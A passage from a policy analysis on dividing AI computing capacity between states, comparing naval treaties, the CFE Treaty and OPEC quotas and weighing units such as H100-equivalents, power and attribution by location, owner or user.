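Britain, France and the United States signed another naval treaty in London in 1936, without Japan. It no longer set national totals. According to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, it limited each capital ship to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns, but allowed 16-inch guns if any of the 1922 signatories stayed out, as Japan did. The system of national shares had already failed, and the limits on individual ships did not last much longer.

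### Tanks and aircraft in Europe, 1990 to 2023

NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, or CFE Treaty, in November 1990, mainly to make a surprise attack impossible. The treaty set equal ceilings for both alliances on five classes of weapon between the Atlantic and the Ural mountains, and gave each side 40 months to get down to them. FAS's *Letter of Transmittal*, the American government's summary for the Senate, sets out the ceilings. The treaty also barred any single state from holding much more than a third of the two alliances' combined total, a limit that FAS's *The CFE Treaty* calls the sufficiency rule.

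| Class | Ceiling for each alliance | Maximum for any one state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 |

The one-state limit mattered mainly to the Soviet Union, which owned most of the Warsaw Pact's weapons and could otherwise have used nearly the whole eastern ceiling itself. Each alliance could also keep no more than 16,500 of its 20,000 permitted tanks in active units, according to Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (2023), and had to keep the rest in storage.

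Equal ceilings are fair only in a formal sense when one side starts with far more. *CFE Treaty*, an encyclopaedia entry, concludes that the treaty forced steep cuts on the Soviet Union but had little effect on NATO's forces, and that this would have been inconceivable before the Cold War was nearly over. If the United States and China adopted equal ceilings on chips, the United States would have to make the larger cuts, as the Soviet Union did.

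The treaty counted a 30-year-old tank the same as a new one. This made counting simple but gave states a reason to scrap their oldest equipment first. The treaty also counted weapons by location, so an American tank used up part of NATO's ceiling if it was in Germany but not if it was in Texas.

The counting rule was deliberately broad. According to FAS's *Article III*, every weapon in the five classes within the area counted, whichever organisation held it, unless it met a listed exception. One exception covered the first 1,000 armoured infantry fighting vehicles held by a state's internal security forces. The Soviet Union soon claimed that several army divisions it had transferred to the navy fell outside the treaty, and gave way only after months of protest from the other parties. Before signing, it had also moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, which the other parties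 disliked but the treaty did not forbid.

The Soviet Union's breakup before the treaty took effect could have ended the treaty. The Soviet Union had agreed with its allies on a Soviet share of 13,150 tanks. The successor states met in Tashkent on 15 May 1992 and divided the Soviet limits among themselves. Russia got 6,400 tanks, Ukraine 4,080, Belarus 1,800, Moldova 210, and Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia 220 each, for the same total of 13,150. The Baltic states took no part.

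The Tashkent agreement is the best precedent for dividing an existing share. The western states did not have to renegotiate their own limits, because whatever Ukraine gained came out of Russia's part. The successor states also had strong reasons to finish quickly, since they all wanted recognition and the weapons were already on their territory. However, Armenia and Azerbaijan were at war when they accepted equal limits, and Azerbaijan later far exceeded its limits without penalty.

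Verification was far more intrusive than for warships. Each party sent the others a yearly list of its weapons by unit and place. Inspectors could visit a quota of the listed sites at short notice, and the host state could not refuse. After the reduction period, the quota was 15 per cent of the sites a year. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also describes challenge inspections of unlisted places, which a state could refuse. Inspectors also watched the destruction of surplus weapons, and satellites helped monitor the area. A joint consultative group handled disputes over definitions and inspections.

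Even a quota of 15 per cent can give inspectors a good chance of visiting a site where a state is cheating. Suppose a state hides extra tanks at 10 of its 100 listed sites, and inspectors choose 15 sites at random. They have about an 82 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the ten. Inspectors would need other means to find tanks hidden at an unlisted site.

By the end of 1995 the parties had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons. However, the division between two alliances became obsolete as former Warsaw Pact members joined NATO. Poland's tanks, for example, still counted toward the eastern total after Poland had joined. In 1999 the parties signed an adapted treaty that gave each state its own ceiling and allowed other European states to join (Tractatenblad, 2001). NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, so it never took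 effect.

Russia suspended its participation in December 2007 and stopped supplying data and receiving inspectors. It formally left in November 2023, nearly two years after launching its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and NATO's members then suspended the treaty too. The inspections worked in that Russia could not stop complying without everyone noticing immediately, but the other parties had no good way to make it come back.

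### Oil quotas since 1982

OPEC's quotas are the only system here that still operates, and they limit a flow of oil output instead of a stock of weapons. Since 2016 OPEC has set them with Russia and other producers, in a group called OPEC+. The members want to keep prices up by holding back supply, but each earns more if it pumps more while the rest hold back.

A quota starts from a baseline, the level from which a member cuts or raises production. If a member's baseline is 4 million barrels a day and the group agrees on a 10 per cent cut, it may pump 3.6 million. If it persuades the others to raise its baseline by half a million, it may pump another 450,000 barrels a day under the same cut, worth more than $10 billion a year at $65 a barrel. *OPEC+ Adopts Plan for 2027 Baselines Ahead of July Output Hike Talks* (Lawler, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2025) reports that Iraq and the United Arab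 Emirates had expanded capacity and wanted higher quotas, while African members' capacity had declined. Nigeria and Angola had their baselines cut heavily, according to PE Media Network's *OPEC set to strengthen its hand*, and Angola left the group at the start of 2024.

OPEC measures its members' output by averaging monthly estimates from outside organisations rather than relying on the members' own reports, as the energy newsletter MEES describes. In February 2025 the members dropped the US government's Energy Information Administration and the consultancy Rystad and added three data firms, bringing the total to eight sources, according to Argus Media's *Opec JMMC sees no need to expedite return of output*. The decision was unanimous, so the members choose collectively, rather than individually, who measures their output.

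The estimates can differ a good deal. For September 2026, OPEC's outside sources put the Emirates' crude output at 3.917 million barrels a day and the International Energy Agency put it at 4.4 million, according to MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026). The Emirates' national oil company disputes the figures. The International Energy Agency's total for all liquids, including condensate (a light oil that OPEC+ quotas leave out), was 5.3 million. A member can therefore earn more from uncounted liquids without exceeding its quota.

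Iraq reported producing almost 4.9 million barrels of oil a day in October 2026, while outside sources estimated 4.491 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Iraq rejects OPEC review that puts oil production capacity below 5 million*. Its target had been about 4.4 million in July, according to Enerdata's *OPEC implements 188 kbd production adjustment July 2026* (2026), so Iraq's own figure makes it look much less compliant than the outside estimate does. Iraq was probably trying to prove a high capacity to get a higher quota. A rule that ties future shares to present holdings may therefore lead states to exaggerate their holdings.

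Members of OPEC and OPEC+ routinely exceed their oil quotas. In Good Authority's *OPEC the phantom menace*, the political scientist Jeff Colgan reports that OPEC members had over-produced 96 per cent of the time since 1982, and that changes in quotas did not typically lead to changes in production. Argus Media reported in 2025 that Kazakhstan and Iraq had consistently produced above target since early 2024. The penalty for over-producing is a promise to pump less later. Iraq has submitted such plans and has repeatedly exceeded its ceiling, according to Shafaq News' *OPEC+ delays 2027 oil capacity review*.

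The 96 per cent figure is good evidence that members cheat but poor evidence of how much they would pump without quotas, because a member can exceed its quota and still pump less than it would have without one. Colgan estimated that members other than Saudi Arabia produced 6.6 per cent less than other factors would predict, a shortfall of 1.6 million barrels a day in 2009, but he doubted that OPEC caused it. *OPEC paper tiger*, a response published by the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that policymakers would be taking a risk if they assumed that OPEC has no influence. The economist Smith showed in *Inscrutable OPEC* that the usual statistical tests can barely distinguish a cartel from a competitive market, and he found strong evidence of cooperation using a different method.

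OPEC+ has been trying to replace bargaining over baselines with measurement. It first planned new baselines for 2025, then postponed them to 2026 and 2027 because members disagreed about the process, according to Argus Media. In November 2025 ministers approved a yearly assessment of each member's "maximum sustainable capacity". According to Argus Media's *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025), this is the average number of barrels a day that a member can bring into production within 90 days and then sustain for a full year, including planned maintenance. Every member would get a quota equal to the same percentage of its capacity, according to the business newsletter Enterprise.

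US sanctions limited who could assess OPEC+ members' production capacity. EnergyNow (2025) reported that OPEC+ planned to have an American consultancy, DeGolyer and MacNaughton, assess 19 of the 22 members. The other three, Russia, Venezuela and Iran, were under US sanctions. A non-American firm would assess Russia and Venezuela, while Iran's capacity would be set at its average output from August to October 2026, as estimated by OPEC's outside sources. An AI agreement would face the same difficulty if a party refused to admit technicians from a rival's companies.

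Saudi Arabia's energy minister praised the assessment because it would reward members who invest in production. That may be sensible for oil, but a rule that based shares of AI chips on capacity would encourage each state to build as much as possible before every assessment, even though a ceiling is meant to limit capacity.

The plan then ran into trouble when the war with Iran disrupted expansion projects, some members did not supply data on time, and the Emirates left on 1 May 2026. The Emirates could produce 4.85 million barrels a day but had a quota of 3.4 million, according to The National's *No more quotas* (2026), so they could use only 70 per cent of the capacity they had paid to develop. By September, even on the lower estimate, they were pumping 470,000 barrels a day more than their quota would have allowed.

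The consultants put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day. *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) reports that Iraq and Kazakhstan both objected that their figures were too low. Iraq's oil minister claimed a capacity of 5.2 million. *Iraq denies intention to suspend OPEC membership, dispute with Saudi Arabia* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that a deputy prime minister said Iraq was seeking a quota of 5.9 million, which is more than the minister said Iraq could pump and so would not limit its production. Unnamed sources said Iraq was considering suspending its OPEC membership, but its oil ministry denied this.

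At their meeting on 29 November 2026, ministers endorsed the assessments as a reference but postponed using them. Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ delays output decision amid shipping cost concerns* reports that talks with the consultants are due to finish by the end of March and that a decision on quotas is due by 6 June 2027. Current targets stay in place for the first quarter, but they do not tightly limit the group as a whole. Trend's *Global oil market faces potential 3.8-mb/d surplus in early 2027* reports that Rystad expects the 17 members with quotas to pump 32.3 million barrels a day against targets of 34.45 million. Iraq was arguing over a number that would matter mostly after the war, which suggests that states will bargain hard over shares they cannot yet use.

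### How the cases compare, and how AI chips differ

| | Warships | European weapons | Oil |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Was the unit well defined? | Yes, for new ships | Yes, though it ignored quality | Yes for output, much less so for capacity |
| Could rivalry move to something uncounted? | Yes, to cruisers until 1930 | Yes, to better weapons and to sites beyond the Urals | Yes, to condensate and new capacity |
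| Could shares change? | Only at a conference of all parties | Within an alliance, by agreement; the wider revision failed | At any meeting, if members agree |
| Could parties see cheating? | Extra ships yes, extra weight often not | Yes, while inspections lasted | Roughly, with estimates that can differ by a tenth |

Good measurement was not enough to keep a treaty in force. The CFE Treaty had the best inspections, but Russia still withdrew. OPEC has lasted longest despite having the worst compliance, perhaps because members can renegotiate at almost every meeting and because small overruns do not endanger anyone. An overrun in AI computing capacity might frighten a rival more than one in oil, so an agreement to divide that capacity could not tolerate as much cheating.

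AI chips improve far faster than the weapons these treaties limited. The Washington powers treated a battleship as fit for service for 20 years, and the 1936 treaty (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*) raised that to 26. The Washington powers also scheduled a conference on technical developments after eight years. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months. If that continued, it would grow about 1,600-fold in eight years. A limit on the number of chips, like the CFE treaty's limits on pieces of equipment, would fail even sooner because it ignores speed. R Street asserts that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, though processing speed is at least a candidate.

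The civilian value of chips also changes what a state gives up. A government that scrapped a battleship saved its running costs and lost nothing that its citizens used, whereas retiring AI chips takes them away from companies that earn money with them and from hospitals, laboratories and offices that use the AI models that run on them. Chips are closer to oil in this respect, but oil left in the ground keeps much of its value, while an idle chip loses most of its value within a few years as better ones come out. OPEC's members also get a higher price for their oil by limiting production. States that limited their AI chips would get mainly security, and only as long as they believed their rivals were limiting theirs too.

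## Choosing what to count and whose it is

The naval powers had to agree on how to weigh a ship before they could apply a 5:5:3 ratio. States that want to divide AI chips likewise need a unit of measurement. They also need a rule for attributing each chip to a state, because a chip in Malaysia can belong to an American company and be used by a Chinese one. Either choice can require one side to give up hardware while sparing the other, so the parties will probably bargain over the unit and the rule as hard as over the shares.

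Suppose State A has a million older chips, each as fast as one H100, and State B has 400,000 newer ones, each as fast as 2.5 H100s. Each of A's chips draws 1.4 kilowatts and each of B's draws 2, including the chip's share of the power for the server and cooling.

| Unit | State A | State B | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 5:2 |
| H100-equivalents | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1:1 |
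| Power | 1,400 megawatts | 800 megawatts | 7:4 |

Now suppose they agree that whoever has more must come down to the other's level. If they count chips, A retires 600,000 chips and is left with 400,000 H100-equivalents against B's million. If they count power, A retires about 429,000 chips and keeps 571,000 H100-equivalents. If they count H100-equivalents, neither retires any chips. A would want to count H100-equivalents, and B would want to count chips.

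### Chips and their speed

Chips are the easiest thing to count, since each is an object with a serial number that an inspector can compare with a list. But the number of chips is a poor measure of computing capacity, because some chips are more powerful than others. The threshold in a US rule of November 2026, for example, is roughly 760 chips if they are H100s, according to ChinaTalk, and about 330 if they are a newer Nvidia chip, according to VOA.

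Under a ceiling of a million chips, A could also replace all its chips with B's model and have 2.5 million H100-equivalents without breaking the agreement.

Processing speed is the number of calculations a chip can do per second, measured in FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. The speed depends on numerical precision, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes the arithmetic faster but less exact. An H100 can do about 990 trillion calculations per second with 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers.

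TPP, the unit of the American caps, adjusts for the precision of the arithmetic, so the H100's 8-bit and 16-bit figures both give about 15,800. A data centre's aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all its chips.

This works well only if halving the bits doubles the speed. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of 54,000, which makes it worth 3.4 H100s. That rating is based on its 4-bit speed. With 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI uses to calculate H100-equivalents, the B300 is only about 2.3 times as fast as an H100. An agreement that uses H100-equivalents therefore has to specify the precision, and probably has to include a table with the rating of every chip model.

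Someone would have to rate each new chip model. National Law Review notes that total processing performance (TPP) comes from manufacturers' own performance claims. Those claims are fairly safe to use while Nvidia wants to advertise how fast its chips are, but a state that designs its own chips and is close to its ceiling would want to understate their performance. The parties could test samples, as American laboratories do before H200s go to China, but a manufacturer might use software to slow a chip during the test and remove the restriction later.

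Speed ratings also ignore memory. If A's chips were H100s and B replaced its own with a million H200s, the two would still be equal in H100-equivalents, but B could serve more people because H200s read their memory about 40 per cent faster.

It seems better to keep speed as the unit and list memory and other figures separately in the declarations. Under the January 2026 policy on sales to China, exporters must report a chip's memory capacity, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and peak power as well as its TPP, according to Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. Combining these five figures into one unit would require weighting them, and each party would argue for the weights that make its own hardware look small.

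A treaty that counted only well-connected chips would encourage chipmakers to produce versions with slower connections, as the US export controls of 2022 did. Those controls covered chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS, the US export-control agency, replaced interconnect speed with performance density, which is processing performance per unit of chip area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes.

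### Power and yearly calculations

Megawatts are attractive because outsiders can estimate them. Satellite images show substations and cooling equipment, and a meter on the supply line gives a reading that is hard to dispute. But a limit on power favours whoever has the most efficient chips. Under a ceiling of 1,400 megawatts, A could switch to 700,000 chips of the model B uses and have 1.75 million H100-equivalents, 75 per cent more than before on the same electricity. China would have good reason to object to this limit while it cannot buy the newest Nvidia chips.

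The parties would also have to agree on where to measure power. An H100 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts, and the server, network and cooling account for the rest of the 1.4 kilowatts in the example. If the limit includes cooling, a state with a hot climate can run fewer chips within it. Many data centres also run websites and company databases unrelated to AI.

Power is still useful as a warning sign or a check on other figures. In May 2025, BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review. A 10-megawatt site could run about 7,100 H100-equivalents with A's chips or 12,500 with B's. If A declared a million of its older chips, which would use about 1,400 megawatts, and its meters showed 2,000, B would want to know what was using the other 600.

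Total calculations per year come closest to what a state actually gets from its hardware. The sum is

peak speed × average utilisation × seconds in the year,

where utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. An H100 that averages 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak does about 1.2 × 10^22 calculations in a year, so A's million chips would do 1.2 × 10^28. If B's chips averaged only 30 per cent, A would do a third more calculations than B, although the two have equal stocks in H100-equivalents.

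Utilisation is hard to see from outside a data centre, and operators treat it as a trade secret. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest comparing power readings with the work an operator declares. Their list of unsolved problems includes estimating the best utilisation a cluster could reach on a given task and the power it would draw at that level. An operator could also pad its declared work with duplicate calculations.

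A yearly limit on calculations has a worse problem, which better sensors would not fix. A state could own twice the hardware it needs, run it at half capacity to stay within the limit, and then double its output in a day. If the limit were on hardware, the state would first have to obtain more chips. Counting calculations per year is therefore better suited to limiting use than to setting national shares.

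Processing speed at a stated precision looks like the best main unit. Inspectors would still count chips of each model, then use the rating table to convert the counts into H100-equivalents.

### The objection that AI has no tonnage

Some critics think the choice of unit hardly matters, because nothing countable in AI corresponds to a warship's weight. The R Street Institute argues that it is nearly impossible to count a model's parameters in a way that tracks its capability, and that a research programme that complies with a treaty looks the same as one that violates it.

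Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, go further. Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, they say it is a category error to apply the "count-and-cap" logic of arms control to AI. States compete, they write, in GPU-hours (an hour of one AI chip's time), model weights, engineers and electricity, and none of these is open to inspections or ceilings. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon without any change that an inspector could see. (A note at the end of the article says that Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument.)

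The claim is too strong for half of that list, since cloud companies bill customers by the GPU-hour and utilities meter electricity. Model weights and engineers are hard to cap, but an agreement on hardware need not mention them. The phishing campaign example is a good argument against relying on limits on use, because the hardware does not change, but it has no bearing on how many chips a state has.

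Dodge and Hochberg also want the United States to impose strict export controls on chips and on access through the cloud. Enforcing those controls requires keeping track of chips, which BIS already does by adding up their TPP. Their position is still consistent, because controlling what one's own companies sell is much easier than inspecting a rival's data centres, and because their deeper worry is that China would cheat. That is a serious objection to a treaty with China, but it would apply just as much if AI had a perfect unit of measurement.

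R Street is right about parameters, but tonnage did not measure capability either. Two battleships of 35,000 tons could differ in their guns, armour and crews, and the naval powers knew it. They divided tonnage because it was expensive, hard to hide and useful in war. AI chips share these properties to some degree. An agreement could allow a state 3 million H100-equivalents without anyone having to judge how good its models are.

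Baker and colleagues distinguish whether a party obeys a technical rule from whether the rule achieves its purpose, which requires separate analysis. Their example is a limit on the number of operations used to train a model, but the distinction also applies to a limit on chips. Even if inspectors established beyond doubt that a state has 3 million H100-equivalents, the limit might not make anyone safer.

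Better algorithms are the main reason a fixed ceiling on computing capacity might fail. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of *g* each year, a ceiling of *C* allows as much after *t* years as *C* × *g*^*t* would have allowed at the start. Assuming for illustration that *g* is 2, a ceiling of 1 million H100-equivalents allows as much after five years as 32 million would have at the start. To cancel this out, the parties would have to retire half their hardware every year, and it is hard to imagine any government agreeing to that.

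Algorithmic progress has less effect on a ratio between two states. If both have the same algorithms, improvements multiply the effective capacity of their hardware by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. If one state is *k* years ahead, its effective capacity relative to the other's is multiplied by *g*^*k*, where *g* is the yearly gain from better algorithms. With *g* at 2, a one-year lead is equivalent to doubling its chips, and a state with 2 million H100-equivalents would need algorithms about 2.6 years ahead to match a state with 12 million.

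According to ChinaTalk, the gap between American and Chinese models is probably narrower than the gap in compute, because Chinese companies can adopt methods that others have developed, train on the outputs of American models and perhaps steal weights. A small share of the world's chips may therefore be enough to build a model not far behind the best. That share is much less useful for running the model at scale, since even a stolen model needs chips to serve its users.

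So the reply to R Street works for an agreement meant to keep two rivals in rough balance, especially in how much AI they can deploy. It is weak for an agreement meant to stop every state from ever building a particular dangerous model, because a fixed ceiling would only delay such a model, and the parties would not know for how long.

### Location, owner or user

Location is the simplest attribution rule to check. A data centre has an address that inspectors can visit, and the state where it stands controls the roads and the power supply. In a crisis that state could seize the chips, whoever owns them. But a state can use capacity in a country that has not signed the agreement. If only the United States and China signed one, chips in Malaysia would count against neither of them.

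Attributing computing capacity by owner would include what a company owns abroad, just as American export controls already follow Chinese companies abroad. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed this reach of the controls in May 2026 guidance, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). Owners also have power over their customers. ChinaTalk reports that in early November, after American officials expressed concern, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent.

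But owners can change nationality on paper, as G42 plans to do. Joint ventures, spin-offs and investment funds would give lawyers plenty to do.

Attributing chips by user comes closest to addressing a rival's main worry, which is who benefits from the computing. It is also the hardest method to apply, because customers come and go within hours and some rent through intermediaries. It is also unclear what should count as use. A Chinese company can rent chips to train its own model or pay for answers from someone else's model, and both use chips on its behalf. It would be sensible to count only chips that a customer has reserved, above some minimum and averaged over a few months.

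### China's rented chips and the American remote-access rule

Chinese companies rent enough chips abroad that the choice of rule matters. ChinaTalk estimated in November 2026 that remote access provides about a fifth of China's compute. Its April estimate was more than a third, but it has since built a new model, so the difference does not show that renting has declined. Rented chips provide about a third of the compute in clusters of more than 2,000 chips, the size suitable for training the most advanced models. That third is roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk calls these numbers illustrative.

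If 1.2 million is about a fifth of the total, Chinese companies can use around 6 million H100-equivalents. That is twice ChinaTalk's central estimate in April, though the change of model may explain much of the increase. With at most 4.8 million at home, China would comply with a ceiling of 5 million if the parties counted by location, but would exceed it by about a million if they counted by user.

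According to ChinaTalk, three data centres in Johor, in southern Malaysia, hold about 94 per cent of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. The combined capacity of these data centres and a site on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam grew by about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October.

ByteDance and Alibaba also applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned the applications without acting on them. These chips would have counted towards China's share if chips were attributed by owner, but not if they were attributed by location. The chips that Chinese companies rent in Johor are left out of China's share under both rules if their owner is not Chinese.

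On 19 November 2026 the United States began to restrict the rentals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that supplies a significant amount of compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. As quoted in National Law Review, the rule sets the threshold at access to "more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'". That equals 758 H100s, 334 B200s or 223 B300s. State A's chips would reach the threshold with only about one megawatt of power.

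The threshold applies to capacity at one data centre or across several that operate as a single pool. A provider therefore can't avoid it by giving a Chinese customer 750 H100s at each of two connected sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies with several sites to consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest. If many do, it would be easier to attribute capacity by user, because an inspector could count the chips in a particular hall.

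The rule is about licences and does not give China a total, but it shows how much a state has to specify before it can attribute chips to users:

- Intermediaries count. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule extends to a customer from elsewhere who trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one.
- The user can change after delivery. If a data centre begins to supply Chinese companies above the threshold, it needs a licence for chips that it installed earlier. Those that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.
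- The seller has to collect information on the data centre's customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre will not provide it, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a violation unless the seller can resolve the doubt.
- Compute that serves only to recommend products or content is exempt. ChinaTalk notes that the operator of the two largest Johor sites gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance, so a generous reading of the exemption could leave out a large part of the rentals.
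- Data centres in the United States are outside the rule, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia.

Until then, BIS had generally advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, since the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the legal authority for every part of the new rule. VOA reported that China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security". If both governments agreed to attribute capacity by user, they would avoid that dispute but would still have to settle the same details.

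BIS also relies on an older control that treats a Chinese company as the user of a data centre when it takes more than half of the computing capacity. This would be a poor rule for dividing shares. If a Chinese company rents 40,000 of a site's 100,000 H100s, none of the chips count as Chinese. If it rents 51,000, all 100,000 might. Both rentals would require a licence under the threshold of 12 million TPP, but that threshold does not determine how many chips belong in China's share. An apportionment agreement should count the chips the company rents.

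### One rented cluster under each rule

States A and B from the earlier example have a million H100-equivalents each, and a third state, C, has 100,000 of its own. A company from A builds a data centre in C with another 200,000 and rents all of it to a company from B.

| Attribution rule | State A | State B | State C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 300,000 |
| Owner | 1,200,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
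| User | 1,000,000 | 1,200,000 | 100,000 |

If A and B each have a ceiling of 1.1 million, both comply when capacity is counted by location, but A is in breach when it is counted by owner and B is in breach when it is counted by user. C has 13 per cent of the total by location and 4 per cent under either of the other rules. If the lease ends and a company from A takes over the data centre, counting by user immediately moves 200,000 from B to A.

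A mixed rule could work better than any of the three alone. The parties would count every chip by location, then move large foreign rentals to the user's total. Here B would add 200,000 and C would subtract 200,000, so no chip would count twice. B might prefer to hide the lease, but C would want to report it because that would free room under its ceiling.

C has this incentive only if it has signed the agreement and is near its limit. Malaysia would have no reason to report Chinese tenants under a treaty between the United States and China, so those two governments would need records from the companies that own or supply the chips. Some of these records already exist. When advanced chips are shipped without a licence to American-owned companies in Malaysia and four other countries, the supplier must send BIS a monthly report with the quantity, the TPP and the ultimate parents of the parties,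 according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). These reports describe the chips at delivery, and the tenant may change later.

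## Setting the shares and the rules for changing them

Once the parties have a unit and an attribution rule, they can bargain over numbers. The main published proposals for limits on the United States and China come from AI safety researchers and an investor, who mostly want to slow AI down. They give less thought to how the limits would divide capacity between the two countries, which is probably what governments would care about first.

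### What a share can rest on

Suppose a leading state has 10 million H100-equivalents and 300 million people, and a follower has 1 million H100-equivalents and 1.2 billion people. They could divide the existing 11 million H100-equivalents on several principles.

| Principle | Leader | Follower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present holdings | 10 million | 1 million |
| Parity | 5.5 million | 5.5 million |
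| Population | 2.2 million | 8.8 million |

Shares based on present holdings suit the leader and don't require any state to retire chips when the agreement starts. But, like OPEC's capacity assessments, they reward states that build before the count. The parties could avoid a rush to build by using the ratio from an earlier date, though they would then argue about which date to use. The United States would want a recent one, because its share of new compute was much lower in 2022–2024 than in 2026.

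Parity suits the follower, and it is the easiest ratio to defend at home because neither government has to explain why it accepted less. The leader can reach parity by retiring 4.5 million of its 10 million H100-equivalents, without transferring any, while the follower builds up to 5.5 million. It could also keep all 10 million and let the follower catch up, losing its lead but no computing capacity.

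Setting shares by contribution works well for capacity that states buy together, like the LUMI supercomputer in Finland. It favours rich states and, if contributions in kind count, states that supply something essential, as Taiwan does with its chip factories. It is less useful for dividing existing capacity, since the leader paid for its own 10 million.

Dividing capacity by population would help India most, because it has about as many people as China but far fewer chips. The United States has roughly 4 per cent of the world's people and most of its AI chips, so it would never agree to a strict population rule. A rule based on need would be a softer version. If the parties decided that a state needs one H100-equivalent per thousand people, the follower could grow to 1.2 million H100-equivalents and a country of 50 million people could have 50,000, regardless of how many the leader held.

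### The ratio and the gap

A rule can narrow the ratio between two states while widening the gap in absolute terms. With the same starting stocks:

| Rule | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freeze | 10 million | 1 million | 10:1 | 9 million |
| Each destroys half | 5 million | 0.5 million | 10:1 | 4.5 million |
| Each adds 1 million a year for three years | 13 million | 4 million | 3.25:1 | 9 million |
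| They split 3 million new units a year 3:1 for three years | 16.75 million | 3.25 million | about 5.2:1 | 13.5 million |
| Each doubles its stock | 20 million | 2 million | 10:1 | 18 million |

Under the 3:1 split, the ratio of the leader's capacity to the other state's falls by almost half, but the absolute gap between them grows by half, so each government could tell its public that it had won.

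Whether the ratio or the gap matters more depends on what the parties fear. In a research race between states with similar algorithms, the ratio better indicates who moves faster. The gap matters more if the parties fear large numbers of AI systems at work, for example in cyberattacks. If one H100-equivalent runs one AI agent, the leader has 9 million more agents than the follower under a freeze and 18 million more after both double their computing capacity.

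Neither number measures the combined danger from the two states. Their ratio stays the same whether both freeze their capacity or both double it, but doubling leaves the world with twice as much capacity for building an AI system that nobody can control.

### Destroying chips in proportion

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has suggested that the United States and China each destroy a fraction of their chips when AI reaches some level of capability. He argues that it is easy to check that a chip has been destroyed and much harder to check that a working chip is not being used to advance AI. He concedes that a well-executed comprehensive deal would probably be better, because the chips could still be used for safety research and ordinary business. Both sides would also need an accurate count of the chips beforehand, since any left out of the count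 would escape destruction.

If both sides destroy the same fraction of their chips, the ratio between them does not change. The length of the resulting delay depends on how much AI progress relies on hardware. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors faster and faster. On that estimate, destroying half the chips would stretch a one-year explosion to about 19 months, and destroying 90 per cent would stretch it to five years.

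These gains would vanish quickly without a limit on new chips. The world's stock has been growing by a factor of 3.3 a year. At that pace, a state that starts with 10 million H100-equivalents would receive another 5 million in about four months, enough to undo a cut of half, and 9 million in six or seven months, enough to undo a cut of 90 per cent.

Cutting both countries' computing capacity by the same fraction would also burden China more. American companies can order replacement chips from Nvidia, while Huawei produces a small fraction of what Nvidia does. If the deal lapsed a year after the cut, the United States would recover first. China might reasonably ask for a smaller cut or a guaranteed right to buy replacements.

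### Limiting new gigawatts

In *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, the venture investor Albert Wenger proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build, without restricting existing chips. He argues that self-improving AI will depend on massive additions of capacity, so even a coarse limit would delay it significantly.

Wenger thinks both countries would gain in other ways. China would have more time to build up demand at home and reduce its dependence on exports, and the United States could fix its energy policy and permitting. AI companies would stop spending heavily on a race that none of them can leave unless the others do too. He expects the stock market to fall, but prefers a managed fall now to a worse one later. Other countries could join and build more computing capacity than their present position would suggest, to serve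 their own populations.

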